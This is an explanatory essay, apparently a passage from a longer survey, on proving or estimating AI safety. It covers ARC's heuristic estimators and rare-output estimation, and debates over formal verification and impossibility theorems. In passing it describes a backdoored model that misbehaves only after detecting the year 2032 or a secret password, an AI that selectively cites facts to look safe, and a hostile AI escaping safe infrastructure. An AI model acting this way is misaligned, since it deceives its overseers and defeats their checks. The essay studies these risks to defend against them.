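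Even if the estimate is right, it isn't enough for a proof. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) summarises another of Goodfire's findings, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raises its average error by only 2.9%. Someone who wants to know what the model usually does can therefore ignore most of the activity. But a proof has to account for it, because the 2.9% is an average, and there could be a prompt on which thousands of weak activations push in the same direction and change the answer. To rule that out, the proof needs a limit on their combined effect, and this kind of limit became useless in the much smaller models that Gross and colleagues studied.

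## The view that something weaker than proof is needed

A proof that a network never misbehaves has to rule out every harmful coincidence among its activations, even if nothing suggests that one occurs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, expects attempts to prove things about large networks to fail because of this requirement. It still wants a formal argument about a network's weights, but one that gives an estimate rather than certainty, for example of how often a model will do something catastrophic. People would revise the estimate whenever they noticed something new about the network.

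### Why a short proof may not exist

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the research on compact proofs but still considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable. Jacob Hilton explains why in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). One reason is the worst-case errors that made the shortest compact proofs weak.

More generally, it's hard to prove that something has no pattern. Mathematicians expect about a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, because nobody has found a reason for any digit to appear more often than the others. Hilton considers a proof of this out of reach.

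Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) suspect in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that this is the normal situation. For example, a complicated function f might give 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no pattern and no bias towards either. It's then almost certainly true that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s, because about half of them should be. But a proof would have to use some special feature of f, and f has none, so the claim is probably true but unprovable.

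A true claim about a network with inputs of limited length always has a proof, but there may not be one short enough to use. Whether there is depends on how much of the network's good behaviour rests on an absence of pattern, which nobody has measured for a large model. Training also gives a network a lot of structure that a proof could use, so the analogy with f may be too pessimistic.

### Two conditions and one failure

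ARC's alternative starts from a rule that mathematicians and physicists already use informally. If you have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, you treat them as independent:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. It holds only until somebody finds a connection between A and B.

Suppose a coding agent wipes a folder when a file name contains an unusual character and the disk is almost full. Each condition occurs in 1 run out of 1,000. If we presume the two are independent, the failure rate is 1 in a million.

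In 10,000 test runs, a tester would see each condition about ten times but would have a 99% chance of never seeing the failure. A tester who only counts failures can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Someone who has looked inside the agent and knows that the failure requires both conditions can get a much lower estimate from the same runs.

Then somebody notices that a popular backup program fills up disks and also puts unusual characters in file names. Because of it, the disk is almost full in 1 out of every 20 runs with an unusual character. The new estimate is

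1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

which is fifty times higher. The 10,000 test runs would still have missed the failure 61% of the time. Yet the correlation between the two conditions is only about 0.05, where 1 would mean that they always occur together. When failures are rare, one weak connection that nobody noticed can easily outweigh everything in the original estimate.

A discovery can also lower the estimate. If the backup program were the only source of unusual characters and never ran on a nearly full disk, the failure could not happen.

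Estimating each condition separately can take far fewer runs than counting catastrophes, and the difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding that by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

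### An estimator in place of a kernel

A proof checker takes a statement and a proof, and gives no verdict until the proof is complete. Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a statement and any number of arguments and always returns a best estimate.

*Research update*, a post about what such an estimator should do, uses the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Each digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate before any calculation is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After twenty such arguments, one for each digit, the estimate is exact.

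ARC also wants the arguments to be "mechanistic", meaning they are derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but 100 random inputs all produce 1. A statistician would estimate the average at about 1. ARC's estimator should revise its estimate only for the 100 inputs it has checked, so with 2ⁿ possible inputs it should return 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0.

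This looks perverse, since the statistician is almost certainly right. ARC replies that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should change its answer when given that explanation. The rule makes more sense for a network that may be deceptive. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The model would pass every test run before then, so the statistician's method would wrongly predict that it will behave normally in 2032.

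As with a proof, only a program has to process the explanation, so nobody needs to understand it. ARC expects it to be written in a formal language, to be no easier for a person to understand than the weights, and possibly to be as long as the network.

### Surprise accounting

Several explanations may fit the same behaviour, so ARC needs a way to choose between them. Hilton's 2024 post proposes to measure how surprising the behaviour still is once you have the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit. The total is

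total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts how many details of the explanation had to come out right for no apparent reason. Without it, you could "explain" anything by listing what happened.

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into two halves, each made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

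| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for ¾ of random inputs | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) = 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

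In the third row, the pattern covers 15 pairs of connections, which adds 15 bits. It makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, so the last gate's chance of giving TRUE rises from 75% to 78.1%, which barely justifies the extra bits. Seven more bits, one for each pair of gates, show that one half is the exact opposite of the other. One of them is therefore always TRUE, which leaves no surprise.

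The last explanation is a proof, but the method doesn't require one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly, the best available explanation would probably be that the outputs look random.

The accounting also helps decide when to stop looking for patterns. Hilton had built the circuit by copying one half and negating it, so there was no further pattern to find. For a trained network, the test is whether the explanation's total surprise is as low as the amount of selection that training applied.

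### Estimating outputs too rare to see

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate the probability of an output too rare to turn up in tests. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of Python. For each source they picked tokens that a model would rank first on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. They found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They allowed the methods under test only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have found no instances of the chosen token.

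Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for having searched. If the search makes a failing input 10,000 times more common than normal, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

The other two methods work even if the output never appears in the sample. The better of them, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then assumes the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The approach is the same as estimating the two conditions of the folder failure separately.

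Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so missing a danger is penalized more heavily than a false alarm. Importance sampling did best. Quadratic logit decomposition came second, and the simplest method, which fits a bell curve, was barely better than always guessing the best constant. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Nobody would have such probabilities for a real catastrophe.

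So the method closest to ARC's approach performed worse than importance sampling, which looks for failures directly. Wu and Hilton still prefer the method closest to ARC's approach in the long run, because importance sampling works only if the search succeeds. For example, suppose a model outputs a hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A search would similarly fail on a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password.

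The experiment was also very different from the failures people worry about. Each "behaviour" was a single token, and the input tokens were independent, unlike those in real text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a new family of scoring rules and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁸ could become eight steps, each with a probability of one tenth.

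### Predicting a network without running it

In 2025 ARC set itself a clearer target, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for every type of network, some mechanistic estimator is on average at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. The estimator may use an explanation of the network, if it is not much longer than the list of the network's weights. ARC expects an estimator that always matches sampling to do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

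The Alignment Research Center began with simple mathematical problems. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that are competitive with sampling on several of them, such as estimating the number of ways to satisfy a random set of logical conditions.

The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) when the inputs follow a bell curve. MLPs are plain networks of weighted sums and functions such as the ReLU.

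For a single ReLU with a standard bell-curve input, calculus gives the average output exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 draws to estimate it to within roughly 0.001. Cumulant propagation extends this kind of calculation to a whole network. It starts from the known input distribution and works out, layer by layer, each neuron's average activity and how much it varies. More accurate versions also track how two, three or four neurons vary together. The method again relies on the presumption of independence, because it leaves out most connections among larger groups.

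In a network with n neurons per layer, one run takes about n² operations. Getting the error down to about ε takes 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes about n/ε². The theorem is about the average over random weights, and it assumes a fixed number of layers, a fairly small ε, and polynomial functions in place of ReLUs.

They then tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked groups of four neurons did worse than sampling. The programs often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC hadn't optimised them for the hardware.

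The results for rare events matter more for safety. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always have given an estimate of zero. The method outperformed every alternative tested, down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million.

None of this yet works for trained models of interest. The method leaves out connections among large groups of neurons, which training can make important. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update an explanation each time training changes the weights.

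The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how far off that is. ARC would consider matching sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, a major breakthrough. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators, to speed up the work on random networks.

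If the method did extend to large models, developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe had occurred in a test. They would need a program that recognises a catastrophe, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits would be imperfect, and a description of the inputs the model will receive. Real inputs have no such description. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer writes that this problem has become a set of well-defined technical questions, but that ARC has spent very little time on them.

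### What the estimate can't guarantee

Christiano and colleagues give an example of how wrong these estimates can be. No positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, but if you treat cubes and sums of two cubes as independent, you expect infinitely many solutions and estimate a 100% probability that at least one exists. The estimate leaves out the fact that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones to start from.

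They point out that the 100% covers only uncertainty from chance, not the possibility that somebody has overlooked a connection. An estimated risk of one in a million is therefore not an upper limit on the risk. A probability bound proved in a world model can mislead people if the model is wrong, but a heuristic estimate can mislead them even if every description it uses is correct.

ARC replies that people can become confident by searching thoroughly for structure, without excluding every possible structure as a proof must. Winer adds that ARC doesn't expect every heuristic argument to be right, only that when one fails, a better one explains the failure. But a better argument that arrives after a model has failed is of little use to whoever deployed it. There is some support for ARC's view in mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems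 in number theory, and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard.

The second drawback of accepting something weaker than proof is that there is no fixed standard for checking it. A kernel has fixed rules, so people can accept a proof from anyone. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates, but they knew of no estimator with all six. Even a good estimator could be misled by true arguments. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and nobody knows which, so the estimate of their sum is 0. If somebody proves that A is +1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made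 the estimate worse. An AI trying to look safe could point out only the true facts that lower its estimated risk.

In ARC's plan, a separate algorithm, rather than the AI, would produce the explanation. It would follow the training and build up the explanation as the network acquires its structure, using no more compute than the training itself. Winer thinks the explanation has to be built during training anyway, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and something might be hidden in a finished network in the same way.

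The estimator wouldn't check that the explanation is accurate. ARC argues that it doesn't have to, because researchers would show that the whole procedure is accurate on average over the randomness in training. The theorem about random networks is a guarantee of this kind. Researchers would still prove a theorem, but about the estimation method instead of a particular model. The algorithm that writes the explanation would then belong to the trusted base, and accuracy on average over many training runs doesn't rule out a run that produces a dangerous model with a low estimate.

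David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who worked on the plan, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explanation of limited size must divide its space between the many things a network does according to their importance, and that nobody knows how to do this. According to a 2026 reply, the plan has since become more concrete and no longer seems to need such a division.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He sees the plan as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before then, and he puts the chance of such a breakdown at 20–30%. If ARC's approach is going to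 fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

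## The view that proof can carry little of the weight

ARC gives up on proofs about large networks but still wants a formal argument about them. Other researchers are more sceptical. They expect proofs to keep catching bugs in ordinary software, but not to settle whether a powerful AI will hurt anyone. They think people will have to rely on tests, threat modelling and judgement for that.

Some of these sceptics like formal methods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test programs on random inputs. He declined an offer to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper. Other sceptics worry about AI more than most people do. The If Anyone Builds It website accompanies a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers "no", because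 a proof about an AI's real behaviour is worthless if we are wrong about how the world works.

### Symbols and the world

A proof needs a complete set of rules to start from. Programming languages have one, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing comparable that anyone could use to predict the effects of an AI's actions. Sceptics conclude that any theorem about the physical world is really about an approximation of it.

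One of their examples is the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software had no internal bugs of certain kinds. They proved nothing about the physical landing or about a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

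Omohundro replies that engineers build reliable bridges without a complete theory of matter. They have equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and they know when these apply. An AI that designs a bridge could attach a proof that the design follows the rules.

This reply is weak because people wrote the rules for designers who want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to fall could search for a design that follows every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice would fail against a powerful adversary. He wants better models, with proofs that cover everything an adversary of a specified kind could do.

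His own example of Rowhammer shows how hard that is. A program that repeatedly reads the same memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells, and attackers have used this to steal cryptographic keys. The attack breaks no rule of the digital model that programmers reason with, because the fault is in the electrical behaviour underneath. Omohundro would model that behaviour and prove that programs never produce the dangerous patterns. This could stop Rowhammer, but somebody had to discover the attack before anyone knew what to add to the model, and a proof in the old model would not have revealed it.

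Proofs can cover the behaviour of physical systems, so the sceptics overstate their case if they mean that this is never possible. In 2015 researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. The proof covers how the aircraft move, provided that pilots follow the advice and nothing on the aircraft breaks. The researchers used simulations to study some of the problems they had found through the proof. Two aircraft are fairly simple to model, and an aviation authority can investigate the assumptions.

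Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because its builders must then convince him that the model matches reality. He would prefer them to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues would answer that such an analysis also rests on beliefs about the world, which are at least written down in a model. Moving the problem helps if the new one is easier to check, as with the bank's fees in the office example, but not if it is a question no scientist can answer.

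Sceptics also argue that a probability bound is not enough against an adversary, who will find whatever failure remains. A DNA machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is no use as a safeguard. The argument is right about that machine but not about all probability bounds. The reservoir's bound holds even if the controller is malicious, because the remaining risk comes from the weather. An adversary can exploit a remaining risk only if it can influence when the failure happens.

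### What it would take to prove that DNA is harmless

*Provably safe systems* proposes that DNA synthesis machines not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and says it would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that the function of about 40% of the RNA in people is unknown, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

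Current simulations are very far from this. In 2022, one of the most advanced covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage.

A simulation also requires data on the body's starting state. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At the same rate, a map of one person's whole brain at one moment would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

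Omohundro replies that you can often prove something about a system without simulating it. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x, velocity v and acceleration a = −kx/m. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

and E changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is 0. So E never changes, and x can never be further from 0 than √(2E/k). The proof covers all future times without calculating the position at any of them. It also needs very little data, since an upper limit on the starting energy is enough.

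This answers the claim that a proof must track every atom. But it works because somebody found a quantity that stays constant, and nobody knows of anything similar that separates harmless from harmful DNA.

Omohundro's better reply leaves biology out of the theorem. A synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that lacks a cryptographic signature from a government database or a safety committee. Engineers would then prove only that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence, which is a claim about locks and software. He points out that the smallpox genome is public and that in 2024 people could buy synthesis machines without such a check for a few thousand dollars.

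A proof of this kind would be useful, and it doesn't require a thousand years of microbiology research. But it only ensures that nobody bypasses the committee, which now decides what is harmful by the same fallible methods as before.

A buyer can check a proof about a synthesis machine but can't easily check that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with no extra wire or altered chip. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect anything. Sceptics therefore expect that relying on such proofs will require continual physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-sensing hardware is meant to reduce this need. A device that senses tampering erases its keys and can no longer sign messages, though someone still has to trust the factory that installed the keys and sensors.

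### Whether verified systems could compete

Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is hopeless to reason about the weights of a large network. Even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for current tools. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic also may not apply to the network that actually runs, because its arithmetic is rounded. Omohundro suggests tracking intervals that contain every possible rounding error. Critics answer that these intervals would grow too large to be useful, as the worst-case errors did in the much smaller networks that Gross and colleagues studied.

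Omohundro largely accepts this and would not try to verify a complex network. He would have the AI write a simple program or control rule for the task and prove that it meets the safety requirements. In his view, an AI that can't supply the proof should not act in a dangerous setting.

Hatfield-Dodds objects here on economic grounds. He is glad to see AI write verified software, but he doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using neural networks for those tasks, and somebody will have to deal with the risks. He also thinks that limiting AI to building tools is unstable. With a few lines of code, a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and sending the answer to a robot as commands.

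Tegmark offers a partial answer in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of what the networks have learned into code. If so, fewer tasks would require a network. He has tested this only on small networks, so for now the objection stands for tasks such as conversation.

The objection is weaker where a program can do the task. Amazon's verified noise generator shows that a proof need not make software slower. The objection is also weaker where the law makes every competitor meet the same standard, as in aviation, where airlines can't gain an advantage by flying uncertified aircraft.

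Safe infrastructure is also limited because a hostile AI might not use it, and could build its own machines somewhere hidden. Omohundro calls this a potentially huge problem. He says the designs he thinks would guarantee safety require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects a period of high risk until they all do.

In these exchanges he describes the aim as building software, hardware and institutions that AI can't exploit, rather than proving that an AI has good intentions. Hatfield-Dodds also wants to use formal verification as one method among several. They still disagree about how much of the physical world people can model well enough to resist an intelligent attacker, and they found a way to bet on the question.

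### The bet on an unpickable lock

In August 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro listed several projects in a post titled *Provably Safe AI*. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that the project would fail or never be attempted, and offered to bet up to $10,000. Goldhaber took the bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

They agreed on these main terms:

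- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has verified a design and made at least three copies of the lock.
- If the locks exist, experts who know the design get to attack them. Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if there have been credible attempts and all have failed.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that are equally secure.

A lock is a good test case because it is small and has one purpose, yet proving it secure requires a model of every way to move its parts. If people can't build that model for a lock, they are unlikely to build one for a laboratory.

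The bet is still open because its first deadline is the end of December 2026. Goldhaber later put the chance of success below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. At the bet's odds, he breaks even if the chance of success is about 9%. If he loses because nobody tried, that will be evidence that few people want to do such work, but only weak evidence that it is impossible.

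### How the forecasts of 2024 turned out

Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. This came true, and AI systems now prove research-level theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

They also thought that within two years, an AI tool might take an afternoon to turn a specification into verified software for controlling an industrial process. A software team in 2024 might have needed a year to build and test such a system. In November 2025, Tegmark reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. In 2026, CryptoProver took about half a day to verify a library that Signal uses, though people had already written the code and prepared the main statements. Google DeepMind's much larger Signal project took four weeks, and most of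 the effort went into specifications. So the forecast was about right for the proofs but too optimistic for projects where somebody first has to work out what to prove.

In their most hopeful scenario, groups would adapt the Llama 4 model in 2025 to write verified software and hardware, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Nothing close to this has happened. Most of the Signal app is still unverified, even though it has had more attention than almost any other program.

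Events have supported each side on the points it was most confident about. Omohundro was right that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. The sceptics had mostly granted that, but predicted that models and specifications would be harder. In the two years since, AI has transformed proof search, but work on the lock had not begun when Goldhaber lowered his estimate.

### Rice's theorem

Some sceptics think that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. They usually start from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "gives an answer for every input", rather than properties of its text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". If some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

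The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No algorithm can always answer it correctly. If an algorithm D could, you could write a program that takes another program's code and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own code. Your program would then run forever if D's answer was yes, and stop if it was no. If you ran your program on its own code, D's answer about it would be wrong.

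Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard argument from there to Rice's theorem:

1. Choose a program q that has the property. Assume that a program that never gives any answer lacks it. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.)
2. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like q.
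3. If M stops on w, the new program computes the same thing as q, so it has the property. If M never stops, the new program never gives an answer, so it lacks the property.
4. An algorithm that could decide the property would therefore decide whether M stops on w, which is impossible.

So nobody can build a verifier that takes any program and always answers correctly whether it is safe. But the theorem doesn't rule out a proof for a particular program. The office's budget program has one that takes only a few lines. The theorem also doesn't apply to a verifier that sometimes answers "I don't know".

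Omohundro's most important reply is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. If a search might run forever, they can give it a time limit and a safe action to take when time runs out. The proof then no longer depends on how the search ends, which may remain unpredictable.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to one fixed network with a limited input length. Such a network always finishes its calculation and has finitely many inputs, so in principle a computer could try them all. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that certifying any specific finite system is decidable in this sense. For a language model, trying every input would take too much computation.

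### Two rulebooks for a gatekeeper

The best of three impossibility papers from 2026 is by Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle asks whether the two rulebooks together can cover every program, and proves that they can't for any of these rules:

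| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets you hold | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A violation of the first rule is easy to confirm by running the program until it happens. Compliance is harder to confirm. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so whoever certifies it has to prove the conjecture. If the search could be replaced with any computation, a complete rulebook would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

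Even violations of secrecy can't always be confirmed. If two runs are compared and one has published something and the other hasn't, the second may have stopped for good or may only be slow.

Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If a sound rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe and the rulebook would be wrong. So no certificate exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker, adding fewer than 950 characters in Pérez-Acle's demonstrations.

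These theorems assume a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. A time limit of T steps makes all three rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and check what it does. But a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any gatekeeper that is always right must take roughly T steps on some programs, which is no faster than running them in a sandbox.

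The proofs support these conclusions, and Pérez-Acle claims no more than that. The paper explains that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing forbidden, not a verdict on every program. Proof-carrying code provides such a list because it admits only programs that come with a proof. It rejects infinitely many safe programs, which reduces usefulness but not safety, and few people would need a program whose only purpose is to contradict its gatekeeper.

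How much usefulness a gatekeeper loses depends on which programs people want to run. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Sound methods were enough to settle the forbidden-action question for 98.2% of them, but the secrecy question for only 42.6% of those with a known answer. In a separate sample of 2.2 million random programs, an 8-step test missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones at the longest program length, and a 128-step test missed none. This result is no reason to trust short tests, because behavior is rarely hidden in random programs, whereas a hostile AI would hide it on purpose.

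Pérez-Acle advises phrasing rules, where possible, so that a visible event shows compliance. For example, "Publish a signed approval before acting" is easier to certify than "never act without good reason".

### A limit that concerns complexity, not safety

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that no fixed verifier can certify all of an AI's safe outputs once those outputs are complex enough. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), measures how short a program can be and still print x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a string of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity.

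Hasan proves that for any sound formal theory there is a limit on n beyond which the theory can't prove any statement of the form

x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n

Suppose it could prove one for n = 1,000,000. A short program could search through all proofs, find the first such statement, and print its x. Writing down n takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. So about 10,020 bits would be enough to print a string that supposedly needs more than a million.

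The theorem is correct, but the difficulty comes entirely from the second half of the statement, which says that the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is greater than n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory can't prove this for large n, whatever other properties x has. Knowing whether an output is safe doesn't require proving how complex it is.

An example shows that the safety conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose each record holds a payment from 0 to 255 and a million bits of camera noise, and the policy caps the payment at 100. About 39% of all possible records comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are common. Most of these records have enormous complexity. Yet Lean can prove that any one of them complies by comparing its payment with 100 and ignoring the noise.

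For some policies, no fixed theory can prove every true claim of compliance. This happens, for example, when compliance depends on whether an arbitrary program runs forever. But those limits come from the older results of Gödel and Turing, and they apply to short programs too.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of seeking one verifier for everything. The advice is reasonable, but following it would not avoid the limit the paper claims. Hasan defines certification as the existence of a proof that a fixed checker accepts, and the program that checks the attached proofs is also a fixed checker.

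### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita draws the broadest conclusion of the three, that no AI can be both truly general and certifiably safe forever. For systems that don't change, the argument combines Rice's theorem with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no algorithm can list every statement that is true in all finite structures, so no algorithm can settle every question about safety on all possible finite hardware. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a general method but still allows particular proofs, such as that of the budget theorem, which covers every finite list of proposals.

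In the newer part, Gumbau Mezquita represents an AI's self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. The main assumptions are that the result depends only on what the program computes, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the change preserves its safety status.

The paper concludes from this that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that can answer only the input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe, but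 the conclusion assumes that this is already known.

A corrected version holds for some rules, such as one where the successor misbehaves only if an unrelated computation eventually stops. But developers can choose a better rule. Suppose the office's purchasing agent rewrites itself every night but can't change the budget program. The budget theorem covers every version, because it relies on no assumptions about the agent. Gumbau Mezquita accepts such restrictions but counts them as a loss of generality. In the office, though, the restriction only stops the agent from overspending and doesn't limit how intelligent it can become.

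The paper also argues that one AI can't reliably supervise another, because a weaker supervisor sees only part of the other's behaviour, and one strong enough to see all of it would itself need supervision. The theorem behind the claim about weaker supervisors applies to those that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. It is correct for them, because a system can always behave well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a strong argument against relying on tests, but not against proofs about a program's code, which don't depend on trying inputs.

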